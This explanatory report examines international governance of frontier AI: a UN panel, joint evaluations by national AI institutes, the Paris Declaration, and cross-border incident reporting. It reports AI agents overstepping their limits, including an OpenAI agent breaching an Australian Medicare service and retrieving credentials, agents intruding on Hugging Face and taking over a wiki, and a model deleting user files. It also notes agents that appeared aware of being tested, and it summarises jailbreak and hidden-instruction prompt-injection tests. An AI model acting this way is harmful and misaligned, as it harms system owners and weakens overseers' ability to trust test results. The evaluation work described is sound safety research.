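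AI changes much faster. The panel cited research finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become roughly 3 to 8 times longer between annual reports. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, they would become more than a thousand times longer, if the trend lasted.

One of the panel's figures went out of date within months. In July it reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. In November the AI company Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That model used tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a minister relying on the July figure would have had a poor idea of what the best systems could do.

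Other findings have lasted better. The panel's July conclusion that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions was still true in September, and the OpenAI case gave it more support. An annual report suits conclusions like this, but test scores belong in frequent updates, which the International AI Safety Report has already tried.

Governments can also reach an agreement before the science is certain. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that industrial chemicals were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The evidence became much stronger over the following months. Because the protocol set modest limits and included a way to change them, the parties could use that evidence to tighten the limits in 1990.

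### Data that companies hold

IPCC authors work from published research, much of it based on data from public weather stations and satellites. Much of the evidence on frontier AI, however, belongs to the companies that build it, and the UN panel has no power to make them share it. The panel found that these companies largely design the methods for testing their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

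In the summer's incident, OpenAI's agents were already getting past real restrictions while the panel's members were describing laboratory cases in their July report. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its agents' role on 21 July, 20 days after the panel's report came out, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The case became public after a second company noticed it, and an incident inside a single company might not become public at all.

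For the September brief, the panel used both companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. That is better than relying on OpenAI alone, but the panel still depended on what others had found and published. WAM (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel. Finlay proposed linking the panel's work with the institutes' work. The institutes' tests could fill some of the gaps, provided developers let them share the results.

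The UN panel could also bring in people from industry, as the ozone treaty's technology panel does. This would give it knowledge that it cannot get from published papers. But it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because far fewer companies build frontier models than used ozone-destroying chemicals, and each has a great deal at stake.

### Shared facts, different choices

Governments may not trust a panel even if it is independent. The United States, the leading AI power, voted against appointing the UN panel's members. Two Americans sit on the panel, but they do not represent their government. An approval process like the IPCC's would commit governments more firmly to the findings, but it would also slow the reports and give any major power a chance to weaken the findings.

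Even governments that approve a finding may refuse to act on it. In October 2018, the IPCC's member governments approved the summary of its report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a statement that would have "welcomed" the report. Global greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 were 54% higher than in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first assessment. They might have risen faster without the IPCC, but after three decades of shared evidence, governments had not done enough to stop the rise.

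The parties to the ozone treaty had an easier choice than governments face with frontier AI. A small number of companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, substitutes became available, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Frontier AI also has few producers, but a government that holds back a model has no obvious substitute for the military or economic advantage the model might give.

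Evidence about AI can even make restraint harder. If a panel shows that new models are much better at hacking than governments had thought, the expected harm rises, but so does the value of having the best model. Suppose that in the game the expected harm doubles from 2 points to 4 and the value of a lead doubles from 3 to 6. A country that hurries alone now gets 2 points instead of 1, and if both hurry, each gets −8 instead of −4. Each government has a stronger reason to hurry than before, even though both have accepted the same accurate report.

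The effect of a report therefore depends on which facts it establishes. Evidence that a model might escape its developer's control should encourage caution, because a country cannot count on an advantage from a system it does not control. Evidence that a model would give a rival a powerful weapon may discourage it. The September brief dealt mainly with control, so it is more likely to bring rivals together than a ranking of national capabilities would be. Yet the Paris Declaration appeared seven weeks later without an American or Chinese signature.

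## Networks of national AI safety institutes

A network of national agencies links officials who do similar jobs in different countries. It usually has no treaty and few staff of its own. Members compare methods, run joint projects and write guidance, but each has only the powers its own government gave it. Unlike international inspectors, members have no right to examine anything in another country.

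### The Network and its new name

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

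The network kept the same members, but its new name describes a method instead of a goal. At the founding meeting, members had also worked on risk assessment and AI-generated content. They now concentrate on measuring what models can do. British officials present this as a way to build public trust and speed up adoption. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes earlier in 2025.

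A narrower purpose makes it easier for a government that dislikes safety rules to remain a member. The United States has stayed, and its standards agency, NIST, publicised the members' first points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. But measurement alone cannot determine which test result should stop a company from releasing a model.

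### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint tests, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later one.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| **Models tested** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four, unnamed |
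| **Tasks** | School mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests, and hacking | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents, and hacking |
| **Languages** | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |

The first test was a trial of the process, using a model that anyone could download. Three institutes gave it the same school mathematics problems, each with eight worked examples and a request to reason step by step. Singapore's institute scored the model at 89.9% and the American one at 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for picking out the final number. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

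A reading test produced a larger gap, for a different reason. The model had to answer questions about a passage and recognise the ones that the passage did not answer. It scored 73.3 at Britain's institute, 77.5 at Singapore's and 82.7 at the American one. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. All three scores were valid, but the British one measured how the model did with little help, while the American one was closer to the best it could do. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, this model would have needed them in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore.

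For dangerous abilities, the higher figure is usually the one that matters, because a determined attacker will also work hard to get the most out of a model, which evaluators call capability elicitation.

#### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages. A third model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked its grades in the languages they knew.

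On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. The automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Its most common error was to approve answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one French example, a model instructed to keep a password secret refused to reveal it but added that it was not "Delta012", which was the password. The grader incorrectly marked the password as protected.

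Some disagreements arose from differences in national law rather than from the model. One prompt tested whether the models would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Because the same answer could be acceptable in one country but not another, laboratories using identical methods would still sometimes reach different verdicts.

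The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which Britain ran. The institutes agreed on how to prompt the model before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this agreement with making review faster than in the first test.

#### Agents that use tools

The third exercise tested agents rather than chat. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks per language, in which agents used simulated tools such as email or a bank account. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. One model behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise,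 although the models and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. Automated graders also did worse, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and language.

A good safety score could also be misleading. One agent resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agent was less able to follow instructions in Farsi, and expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

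For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The models solved almost no extra puzzles when the testers doubled the text they could process per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words). Faults in the test environment made more difference. They appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

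The institutes learned a good deal about testing methods from the three joint tests, and they found errors that a single laboratory might have missed. The tests provide much less evidence about the dangers that led governments to create the institutes. None of them covered biological or chemical weapons, and none of the reports describes a joint test of an unreleased model.

#### Who ran the tests

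Singapore and Britain ran models in all three exercises, and Australia in two. The United States helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any exercise. Kenya's role did grow, as its institute went from checking answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and designed the scoring.

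Adan and colleagues concluded that countries can contribute to evaluations without gaining the ability to do their own. Canada's position suggests that national income does not fully explain this, and the records do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger role. The division of labour may also have affected the results. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya had little control over them, although its staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili.

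### Shared guidance on evaluation

In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on: evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions they had not settled, including how to test a complete product instead of just the model inside it.

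The Network's first full guidance document followed in July, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES (2026), as the Network abbreviates its name, wrote it for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated evaluations, which the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines as repeatable tests that score each answer without direct human judgement. The document takes evaluators through four stages:

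1. Define the purpose of the evaluation and choose suitable tests.
2. Fix the model's settings and the scoring rules, so that others can compare the results.
3. Improve the prompts and tools until the test measures the level of performance that matters for its purpose.
4. Keep logs, look for faults and correct them.

The second and third stages address the problems the three laboratories encountered in 2024. But the guidance took another 20 months, and the members left more detailed advice on agents for later, as AISI reported from Seoul. The document builds on an earlier American one, NIST AI 800-2, which fits Raustiala's observation that networks tend to spread the methods of powerful regulators.

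### Money, powers and access

The institutes differ widely in their budgets and powers. The funding figures below come from different years and cover different things, so they show only rough scale.

| | Funding | Legal power over developers | Joint tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | About £66 million a year in 2025 | None of its own | All three |
| **United States** | About $10 million from Congress for 2024 | None of its own | The first |
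| **Singapore** | S$50 million for the university centre that hosts it | None of its own | All three |
| **Canada** | C$50 million over five years | None of its own | None |
| **EU AI Office** | Part of the European Commission's budget | The Commission can demand information and access, and impose fines | The third |

The EU's AI Office is unusual because it belongs to a regulator, the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. These powers mostly apply to models already on the European market, so they do not guarantee access to a model still in an American laboratory.

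Institutes elsewhere rely on agreements with companies. The first American agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, but they were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's institute, UK AISI, has built up similar access and uses it to track dangerous abilities. In 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-stage cyberattacks from start to finish.

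### Washington's block on early access

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

The administration reversed its position in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the British institute early access. Narayan confirmed the change the next day. When Bloomberg asked how long it would last, he said that a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted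 in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Rozen described the original instruction as a request. If so, the administration needed no new law to cut off Britain's institute, the best-funded of its kind, because the companies had no legal duty to give Britain anything. Membership of the Network did not protect Britain either, since members never promised each other access to models. Britain restored its access through personal diplomacy, which a smaller member such as Kenya would find much harder.

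The block may have been reasonable from Washington's point of view. A model that is very good at hacking is valuable to spies, and each additional laboratory that holds it could leak it. But if each government lets only its own testers study its companies' models before release, the other members can warn of problems only after the models are public.

### The Paris Declaration

Four weeks after the reversal, governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration at a remote meeting that France organised. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands has three main commitments:

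- The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and a public collection of test methods and results.
- Everyone involved in AI will take responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose known risks and support independent testing, and governments recognise the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.
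- Governments, researchers and developers will share information and build early-warning systems for serious incidents.

Under the first commitment, the Network could help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. The second might have solved the access problem, but developers agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices. A company can therefore honour the declaration without changing its current arrangements.

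The nine governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Only four of them belong to the Network. Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU as a body did not sign. Singapore's absence is striking because its institute had helped lead all three joint tests. The nine companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were not among them.

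The declaration remains open to new supporters, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could still take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain plans to promote common standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

### How bank supervisors made a network work

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision shows that a network can have great influence without a treaty. In June 1974, West German authorities closed Herstatt Bank during a trading day. Foreign banks had already paid it in German marks and were still waiting for their dollars. The central bank governors of ten leading economies set up the committee later that year. It has a small secretariat in Basel, and its decisions have no legal force.

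In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed that international banks should have capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted for risk. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule. The committee's members could put it into effect because they already supervised banks at home and could punish those that broke the rules.

Market power also helped. In January 1987, the United States and Britain proposed a joint capital rule. Foreign banks needed to do business in New York and London, so other governments had good reason to negotiate a common version. An AI network would need similar pressure from countries that developers depend on for markets or computing power. The United States has both, but it joined neither the third joint test nor the Paris Declaration.

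Banking supervisors then faced the same measurement problem as the AI institutes. In a 2013 study, the committee asked 32 large banks to assess the risk of identical imaginary portfolios. Their answers varied so much that a bank with a capital ratio of 10% could have reported anything from about 8% to 12%, depending on its methods. The committee's 2017 reforms therefore limited how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own calculations. AI institutes could similarly require a minimum set of safeguards for any very capable model, even one with reassuring test scores.

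A common rule can also miss the main danger. Northern Rock, a British bank, met its capital requirements shortly before it collapsed in 2007. Its main weakness was its dependence on short-term borrowing, which the requirements did not cover. Peer pressure also has limits. In 2014 the committee's reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" but could not make the EU change them.

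### Proving agreement by measuring the same object

National measurement institutes, which maintain standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt, have gone further than bank supervisors in showing that their results agree. In 1999, the directors of institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement, under which each accepts the others' calibration certificates. It is a technical arrangement between laboratories, not a treaty. An institute earns recognition in four steps:

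1. A coordinating laboratory sends the same object, such as a metal weight, to each participant in turn.
2. Each institute measures it and reports a value with a margin of uncertainty.
3. The organisers calculate a reference value and publish how far each institute was from it.
4. Other institutes review its methods and quality controls, and then approve a public list of the measurements it can do and how accurately.

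A common test of whether two laboratories agree divides the difference between their results by their combined uncertainty:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the laboratories' results, and the ranges x₁ ± U₁ and x₂ ± U₂ should each contain the true value 95% of the time. The results agree if E is 1 or less.

The AI institutes' first joint test would have failed on reading. Britain reported 73.3 ± 0.4 and the United States 82.7 ± 0.3. Dividing the 9.4-point difference by the combined margin of 0.5 gives an E of about 19. If the published margins are standard errors, the 95% margins are roughly twice as wide and E falls to about 9, still far too high. On mathematics, Britain reported 94.8 ± 0.6 and the United States 96.4 ± 0.5 after the corrections. E is then about 2, or about 1 with the wider margins, which is close to agreement.

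The reading result does not mean either laboratory was incompetent. A steel bar is longer when it is warm, so measurement institutes agreed to state lengths at 20°C. AI institutes need similar reference conditions, such as a fixed amount of effort spent improving prompts. The guidance from Seoul is a start, but it lets evaluators choose settings to suit their own purposes.

Open-weight models would make good test objects, because every laboratory can have an identical copy. An institute could prove its skill on these and then test a closed model that only it could access. The other members would accept its findings, just as a country accepts a foreign calibration certificate for a weight that its own laboratory has never tested. Kenya would not need an early copy of every American model, and a developer could go through one thorough test instead of ten.

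However, this would work less well for AI than for weights. Unlike a weight, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, and the output of some agents in the third exercise included remarks that they were in a simulation. Comparisons of physical standards can also take years, and an AI test would be obsolete by then. The institutes would have to repeat their comparisons for each new type of test, because skill at testing chatbots would not prove skill at testing agents.

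### Secrets and the power to act

Recognition would also require members to share sensitive findings. A detailed report on how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and published test questions lose their value once developers train models on them. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute called for enough detail for others to understand and trust the results. AISI noted that the institute would still withhold dangerous data and successful jailbreaks.

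Bank supervisors face a similar problem with confidential bank data. Many countries let them share it only with foreign authorities that have equivalent secrecy rules, and often only for supervision. AI institutes could adopt the same conditions and also promise developers that governments would not pass their secrets to competitors or use a reported weakness for spying. Developers would find that promise hardest to believe from an institute with close ties to intelligence agencies, although those ties also give it expertise in cybersecurity and weapons.

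A result that every member trusts has no effect unless someone can act on it. Suppose the Network's members agreed that a new model could guide a novice through a serious cyberattack. The European Commission could order the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the EU market. Britain's institute could warn ministers and try to persuade the developer, but it would have no power to block the release. Bank supervisors rarely have this problem, because the officials who meet in Basel can usually enforce their agreements at home.

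## Reporting AI incidents across borders

Tests cannot catch every danger before release, and some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened during training and testing. The people affected may be in another country and may not know anything has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI told the Australian government almost three months later, and no international agreement on AI required it to report sooner.

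### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

- An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or contributes to it.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because a safeguard held.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has done so.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. It calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards", a category that covers most near misses. The OECD's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) counts as an incident because users had already lost their data.

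The Australian case involved all three. The flaw in the statistics server was a vulnerability, and the agent's use of it was an incident, if unauthorised access counts as harm. Shortly before, the same agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, which was a near miss.

The label on an incident report can affect how quickly anyone reads it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI told Australia about a "security vulnerability" by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the email for a day and a half.

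### The elements of a notification rule

Notification is a duty or promise to tell other governments about an event within a set time. Any such rule has seven elements:

- The trigger is the kind of event that starts the duty. A narrow trigger misses new kinds of failure, while a broad one buries officials in trivial reports.
- The reporter is whoever has to report, such as a company, a victim or a government.
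- The recipient may be a national regulator, an affected country or an international body. Rivals such as the United States and China may also want a direct channel of their own.
- The deadline runs from a starting point, which may be the event, its discovery or its confirmation. These can be weeks apart.
- The content is what the report must include. First reports usually have gaps, so many rules also require updates.
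- Confidentiality rules limit who may see the report and how they may use it.
- The consequence is what follows from a report, such as help or a fine, and what happens to someone who stays silent.

Governments have made different choices in three older fields:

| | Nuclear accidents (1986 convention) | Disease outbreaks (International Health Regulations) | Air accidents (Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention) |
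|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | An event that meets two of four criteria, or any case of four named diseases | An accident or serious incident |
| **Reporter** | The state responsible for the facility or activity | The state where the event occurs | The state where it occurs, or the airline's state if the first does not know |
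| **Recipient** | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The World Health Organization (WHO) | States that registered the aircraft or host its operator, designer or manufacturer |
| **Deadline** | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after an assessment, which may take 48 hours | Minimum delay, then a preliminary report within 30 days |
| **Content** | Time, place and nature, then likely cause and spread | Cases, deaths, laboratory results and control measures | Basic facts, then causes and safety recommendations |
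| **Confidentiality** | The reporting state may share details in confidence | WHO may at first keep a report from other states | Investigators protect recordings and witness statements |
| **Consequence** | No set penalty for silence | No penalty, but WHO can use other sources | Recommendations, without blame |

### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. The resulting Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers civilian and military facilities but makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

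The main weakness of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is that the state responsible for an accident decides whether the release is significant enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments about the source, and none accepted responsibility. Scientists later traced the release to the southern Urals in Russia, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied being the source. The levels over most of Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report the release even if the material was its own.

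Other countries could measure traces of the ruthenium, but an AI agent may leave no trace that its victim notices. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A rule for reporting AI incidents therefore has to depend more on the developer's own monitoring.

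### Disease outbreaks

When SARS, a severe respiratory disease, emerged in southern China in November 2002, the international rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China had no legal duty to report SARS and first did so in February 2003. Governments replaced the rules in 2005 with the current International Health Regulations, which ask four questions about any event:

1. Is its effect on public health serious?
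2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A state that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO. Whatever its answers, it must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus and new types of human influenza. The questions would suit AI well because they can cover dangers that the drafters did not foresee.

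WHO can also act on news reports or information from other governments. It then asks the state concerned to confirm the information, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply.

Governments amended the regulations in 2024. The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them. The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to support implementation. States must now also apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause. The amendments kept the 24-hour deadline and added no penalty for missing it.

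### Why governments under-report

Honest reporting can hurt a country's economy. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain, the EU and the United States had announced travel restrictions on southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. The International Health Regulations require states to justify such restrictions, but WHO cannot make states lift them.

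China had been slower at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019 and the next day asked China to confirm it. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline had passed. Fear of travel and trade bans can explain only part of China's delays over SARS and COVID-19, because local officials also feared blame from their superiors.

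Suppose a government loses 10 points in trade and travel if it reports an outbreak, and 15 points if it is caught hiding one. It does better to hide the outbreak unless the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. If other countries limit their reaction so that the government loses only 3 points by reporting honestly, it does better to report once the chance of discovery passes one in five. Other countries can therefore encourage reporting by reacting with restraint, even if they get no better at detecting outbreaks.

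An AI company that reports an incident could face a lawsuit, a fine or a ban on its model, and its home government may want to protect it. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In 2023 it planned a similar measure for ordinary cyberattacks, which would limit how agencies could share what victims told them, according to BusinessLIVE's *Australia beefs up cyber defences after rise in attacks* (2023).

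### Air accidents

In aviation, under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and any inquiry into blame must be separate. The state where the accident happened leads the investigation. The states of the airline and manufacturer can send representatives, who may examine the wreckage and records. Investigators aim to publish a final report within a year, and authorities that receive a safety recommendation have 90 days to say what they will do about it.

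Investigators also study serious incidents, such as near-collisions between aircraft. American pilots can report smaller errors confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. If they report within ten days, they normally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A state can still end up investigating itself, as Iran did when it led the inquiry into the Ukrainian airliner it shot down in January 2020. Canada and Ukraine criticised the final report as inadequate. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms each published findings after the break-in at Hugging Face. An air accident investigator, however, has a legal right to the evidence whether or not the airline cooperates.

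### Current AI reporting

Public databases record many AI incidents, and some scientists have proposed an international registry. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses the OECD's monitor to show a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. But the monitor draws on news coverage, so some of the increase may reflect greater press interest. The monitor also misses incidents that companies don't disclose.

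Legal duties to report incidents are newer and uneven. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 days for severe disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

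Some failures fall between these categories. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI knew about the takeover but did not disclose it because it did not consider it a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode does not fit neatly under either security breaches or serious harm in the EU code.

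OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September. The company aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify an outsider, have no fixed timetable. A breach of a foreign government's server would probably be a complex case.

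### Requests at the Security Council

The UN Security Council discussed AI at a high-level meeting in New York on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) described what the speakers wanted:

- Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share new vulnerabilities.
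- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.
- Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did.

Amodei's reporting trigger is the narrowest and would probably exclude a case like Australia's. Delangue addressed what reports should contain, and the records he wants would be AI's closest equivalent to a flight recorder. Xinhua's account mentions no proposed deadline or penalty, and the Paris Declaration set no deadline for its rapid alerts either.

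Albanese was in New York that same day, telling reporters how long OpenAI had taken to notify his government.

### The Australian case

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. When the agent could not get the data, it found a way into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which drew on the company's statement. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

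Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age examined, give most of this timeline in Australian time:

- 19 June: the agent breaches the service.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past training and testing.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails the public tip-off address.
- 11 September: Services Australia's staff find the email during a daily check.
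- 15 September: they confirm the vulnerability. They also alert the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.
- 19 September: nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. A strict reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have removed most of the 29-day delay, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

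The first report was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. A duty to send updates would matter here, because stolen credentials can remain useful after someone fixes the original flaw.

Each of the older rules puts the duty on a government, so the US government could have complied only if OpenAI had told it about the breach. Suppose that American law had required OpenAI to do so on 12 August. The three rules would then have worked like this:

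| | Who would have told whom | By when | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | The United States would have told Australia and an international agency | Immediately, so about 12 August | Washington could have judged the breach too minor |
| **Health** | The United States would have told an international body, which could have alerted Australia | 15 August, after 48 hours to assess and 24 to notify | The body might have kept the report confidential at first |
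| **Aviation** | The United States, as the operator's home state, would have told Australia, which did not know | With minimum delay, so about 12 August | Australia would have needed OpenAI's records to investigate |

The health rule has the most useful trigger for this case. Albanese called the breach minor, so a rule limited to serious harm might have missed it. The health rule requires a report when the answer to at least two of its questions is yes. This breach was unusual, since it may have been the first time an AI agent hacked a government website, and it had already crossed a border. The health rule also requires a state to report evidence of a danger from abroad within 24 hours, so Australia would have had to warn the international body by 16 September, a week before Albanese spoke publicly.

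The aviation rule would have done more after the first warning. If the breach had counted as an accident, Australia would have led an investigation with American participation and would normally have published its findings. Instead, Australia released the 18 recommendations of a rapid review but not the review itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The 30-day limit for a preliminary report would have needed changing, because it runs from the accident and would have expired on 19 July, before OpenAI found the breach.

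None of the existing AI rules filled the gap. California's law probably did not apply, because nobody was hurt. Even if the EU code's five-day reporting limit applied, the report would have gone to Brussels, not Canberra. Australia already requires some critical infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* noted, but they can report only the attacks they detect.

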